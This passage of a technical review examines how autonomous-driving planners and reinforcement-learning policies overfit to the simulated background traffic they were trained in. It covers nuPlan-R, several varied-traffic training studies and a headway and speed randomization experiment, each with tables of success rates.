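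Mu and colleagues' test with drivers who were 10% more aggressive is still the 2026 result most relevant to slightly harder traffic, although a safety check may have helped their policy.

### Learned traffic in place of IDM cars

*nuPlan-R* keeps nuPlan's scenes but changes the traffic model. A diffusion model, a neural network that gradually refines random movements into plausible ones, controls only the cars that matter most to the ego vehicle, judged by their distance, relative speed and direction. All other cars replay their recorded movements, which saves computing time.

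The table shows scores out of 100 for two sets of scenes, first with IDM cars and then with the learned traffic. The recorded driver replays the human's path and does not react to the new traffic.

| Planner | Type | Random scenes | Hard scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | rules | 91.6 → 90.6 | 75.2 → 67.3 |
| IDM | rules | 72.4 → 70.8 | 62.3 → 57.5 |
| PDM-Hybrid | rules with a learned part | 91.3 → 90.5 | 76.1 → 67.4 |
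| Diffusion Planner | learned | 83.2 → 88.5 | 68.8 → 75.7 |
| PlanTF | learned | 78.9 → 85.0 | 60.3 → 73.4 |
| RasterModel | learned | 68.6 → 66.3 | 52.4 → 51.1 |
| UrbanDriver | learned | 60.9 → 66.2 | 49.1 → 55.7 |
| GC-PGP | learned | 56.5 → 59.8 | 42.8 → 46.1 |
| Recorded driver | human | 75.9 → 94.3 | 68.8 → 85.9 |

On the hard scenes, PDM-Closed led PlanTF by 15 points among IDM cars but trailed it by 6 in the learned traffic, so a developer would choose a different planner depending on the traffic model. On the random scenes, PDM-Closed lost only one point in the learned traffic and stayed ahead.

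These results fit the paper's view that IDM cars had favoured rule-based planners. Its claim that the new traffic is a fairer test is less certain, because the new traffic may favour the learned planners. Several of them learned by imitating recorded drivers, and many of the background vehicles are now recordings. The recorded driver gained 17 points on the hard scenes, more than any planner, so the traffic became much easier for anything that drives as the human did. PlanTF's 13-point gain may therefore reflect a better match with the traffic, not a better ability to handle other drivers.

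RasterModel is an exception, a learned planner whose score fell on both sets. Knowing whether a planner is learned or rule-based is therefore not enough to predict how a new traffic model will affect it.

The change in *nuPlan-R* is also large, because the learned cars swerve around obstacles and cut in, which IDM cars never do. The experiment shows that scores and rankings depend on the traffic model, but not whether the rule-based planners would have scored lower among IDM cars with slightly shorter headways.

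### Early experiments with varied training traffic

Researchers noticed overfitting to training traffic well before BehaviorBench, and several tried to solve it by varying that traffic. In 2021, for example, Zhang, Macke and colleagues trained policies for their congestion-reducing cars with 1,650, 1,850 or 2,000 cars an hour on the main road and tested them at flows from 1,600 to 2,000. The busiest test flow is only 21% above the lightest training flow, so this is one of the smaller changes in the literature.

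A policy trained at 1,650 cars an hour did worse as the road got busier. The policies trained at 2,000 were the most robust across the range. The researchers' explanation is that heavy inflow produces both crowded and sparse stretches of road, while light inflow produces mostly sparse ones, so training in the hardest traffic also gave the policies practice in easier traffic.

Training in irregular traffic had a similar benefit. Some policies trained with the automated cars evenly spaced among the human-driven ones, and others with the automated cars placed at random. The policies trained with random placement did better in tests with either arrangement. Random placement apparently produces enough evenly spaced stretches for a policy to learn from.

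However, the researchers studied only congestion, measuring average speed and the number of cars leaving the road per hour, and did not measure crashes. A policy could keep cars moving at every traffic flow and still depend on other drivers to make room.

Lee, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Driving Policy Learning with Guided Meta Reinforcement Learning*, studied crashes at a junction without traffic lights, where the ego vehicle has to turn left across one stream of cars and join another. They wanted background vehicles that ranged from obstructive to generous, so they gave each one the reward

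own reward + β × ego vehicle's reward.

A driver with β = −1 gains whatever the ego vehicle loses and tries to block it, while a driver with β = 3 gives way readily. Training one network on the whole range at once did not produce sensible aggressive drivers, so the researchers first trained separate policies for β = −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3. They then trained a single network that stayed close to each of these policies when its β was near that policy's value.

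Two earlier policies had trained only with IDM cars. The better of them drove well among IDM cars but crashed often among the learned drivers, which the researchers attribute to overfitting. In one example, it crashed while trying to squeeze through a narrow gap between aggressive drivers. The researchers' own policy, which had trained with IDM cars in half of its scenes and learned drivers in the other half, waited for two drivers who would let it in. It also did better among drivers outside its training range, with values of β down to −3.

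A variant of the experiment used the same mixture, but the learned drivers had trained without the separate policies as guides, so their behaviour did not match their β. The ego policy trained with them did well in its training traffic and poorly among new drivers. Developers who vary a number in the background vehicles' rewards therefore also have to check that the vehicles' driving changes.

Zhang, Xue and colleagues, also in 2023, tried to make varied traffic dangerous without letting it ram the ego vehicle. Each background vehicle has a social angle φ, which sets how much it cares about others:

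reward = cos φ × own reward + sin φ × average reward of the others.

Each driver has an angle that describes how much it cares about others, from 0° for a selfish driver to 90° for one that cares only about the others. In the first stage of training, all cars know one another's angles and learn to drive accordingly. In the second, an adversary tells the background vehicles a false angle for the ego vehicle, so that they misjudge how it will behave. The background vehicles no longer learn at this stage, so the adversary can only make them drive as they would around some other kind of driver.

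The researchers trained one ego policy in each of six kinds of traffic, including IDM cars and cars that attacked directly. They compared the policies on four road layouts, with 8,000 test runs per policy on each layout. They report that the policy trained in misinformed traffic did significantly better than the others in almost all the traffic it had not trained in. This supports training on difficult but reasonable drivers. But some of these changes in traffic were very large, as the collapse in success rates at the merge showed.

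### Randomized headways and speeds

Lin, Xie and Liu (2024), in *Autonomous Vehicle Decision and Control through Reinforcement Learning with Traffic Flow Randomization*, kept the IDM and varied its settings, so their study is much closer to a test in slightly harder traffic than any study that replaces the traffic model.

In the main experiment, the ego vehicle joined a road from a ramp and controlled only its acceleration. Every car in the fixed training traffic had the same settings, while in the randomized traffic each new car's settings were drawn from normal distributions centred on those fixed values.

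| Setting | Fixed traffic | Range in randomized traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Headway | 1 s | 0.5 to 1.5 s |
| Top speed | 8.33 m/s | 7.33 to 9.33 m/s |
| Maximum acceleration | 2.6 m/s² | 1.8 to 3.4 m/s² |
| Maximum braking | 4.5 m/s² | 3.5 to 5.5 m/s² |
| Acceleration exponent δ | 4 | 3.5 to 4.5 |

Nearly all cars fall within these ranges, and about two-thirds have a headway between 0.83 and 1.17 s and a top speed within 0.33 m/s of the fixed value. The average driver is the same in both kinds of traffic.

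The researchers also used LimSim, a simulator in which the cars near the ego vehicle plan a new path every half-second, chosen for smoothness, speed and low risk. They trained one policy in each of the three kinds of traffic, then tested every policy in every kind, running each combination 1,000 times. A run succeeds if there is no collision.

| Trained in | Tested in fixed traffic | Tested in randomized traffic | Tested in LimSim traffic |
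|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed traffic | 98.5% | 56.0% | 95.2% |
| Randomized traffic | 91.6% | 99.3% | 98.2% |
| LimSim traffic | 76.4% | 66.7% | 97.5% |

The policy trained in fixed traffic crashed in 1.5% of runs among identical drivers and in 44% among drivers who varied around the same average. Some of this 42.5-point rise may occur because randomized traffic is harder. The LimSim policy, which had trained in neither kind of traffic, gives an estimate of that effect. Its crash rate rose by 9.7 points, from 23.6% to 33.3%, which leaves about 33 points of the first policy's rise that added difficulty does not explain. This is strong evidence of overfitting to uniform traffic, although the rates count every collision, including those that were not the ego vehicle's fault.

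A more sophisticated traffic model does not necessarily make a test more revealing. The policy succeeded 95.2% of the time in LimSim traffic, where cars follow a completely different model from the IDM. That test exposed far less of the weakness than modestly varying the IDM's own settings did.

The policy trained in randomized traffic crashed in 8.4% of runs in the fixed traffic, even though the fixed settings lie in the middle of its training range. This may be because its training included many average drivers but hardly ever a long line of identical ones. A line of identical cars may have no gap that is better than the others.

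To find out which settings mattered, Lin and colleagues trained more policies, each with one setting fixed and the others randomized. They then tested each policy in the fully randomized traffic.

| Setting held fixed in training | Success in randomized traffic |
|---|---|
| None | 99.3% |
| Acceleration exponent | 99.9% |
| Maximum acceleration | 97.3% |
| Maximum braking | 94.2% |
| Headway | 92.5% |
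| Top speed | 65.0% |
| All five | 56.0% |

A policy trained without variation in top speed did almost as badly as one trained without any variation. Variation in headway mattered much less. Top speed probably matters more because it changes when other cars arrive. At 8.33 m/s, a car 100 m away takes 12 s to arrive, and a car that is 0.33 m/s faster travels 4 m further in that time. The policy receives the other cars' speeds as an input, but it may not learn to use them if nearly all the cars in training have the same top speed.

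A second experiment on a two-lane motorway found a similar but smaller effect. In randomized traffic, the success rate of the policy trained in fixed traffic fell from 100% to 80.4%, while the LimSim policy's fell from 99.7% to 89.0%. The randomization in this experiment also made drivers far more eager to change lanes, so the change in traffic was not slight.

Lin and colleagues give a single success rate for each training condition, with no range across repeated training runs. Random variation between runs could explain a gap of 2 or 5 points between two policies, but is unlikely to explain a gap of 34.

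### Tests of a small change in one setting

These experiments provide strong evidence that policies overfit to their training traffic, but much less evidence about how well a slight change in traffic reveals this overfitting. Most replace the whole traffic model or, like the density test in *DriveVLM-RL*, double the number of cars. Even when the change is modest, it usually involves several settings at once.

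| Setting | Closest test to a small change | What else differed |
|---|---|---|
| Density | Lin and colleagues: 29% more cars entering the road | nothing between the two tests, though both used a different traffic model from training |
| Headway | Mavrogiannis and colleagues: 1.2 s instead of 1.5 s | acceleration, braking and lane-changing habits |
| Target speed | Lin and colleagues: a spread of about 1 m/s either way | headway, acceleration and braking |
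| Lateral offset | Distelzweig and colleagues: cautious drivers rewarded for keeping to one side of the lane, apparently by half a metre | the whole driving style |

The leave-one-out results for headway and top speed come close to separating the effects of these settings, but they only show what a policy misses when one kind of variation is left out of training and the test stays the same. To find out how a policy trained in uniform traffic would do if only the headway changed, researchers would need to test it in the same merge with fixed speeds and a headway of 0.9 or 0.8 s instead of 1 s.

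The density results come closest to what a tester needs. Lin and colleagues tested the two motorway policies trained in IDM traffic on LimSim's motorway, raising the number of cars entering it in two steps. Neither policy had trained in LimSim or at the higher densities.

| Cars entering, compared with training | Success, trained in fixed traffic | Success, trained in randomized traffic |
|---|---|---|
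| Same | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| 29% more | 93.9% | 99.8% |
| 43% more | 66.5% | 99.9% |

At the original density, the two policies were 1 point apart. With 29% more cars they were 6 points apart, and with 43% more they were 33 points apart. The denser traffic was still manageable, because the policy from randomized traffic hardly ever crashed. A moderate increase in density was therefore enough to distinguish the policy that had overfitted from the one that had not.

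At the merge, the same method separated the policies much less. The policy trained in fixed traffic did only 4 points worse with 59% more cars, although it had crashed in 44% of runs with the randomized settings. It mainly had trouble with drivers going at different speeds, and adding cars exposed little of that weakness. A small change that affects a habit the policy relies on can reveal overfitting that a larger change to another setting misses.
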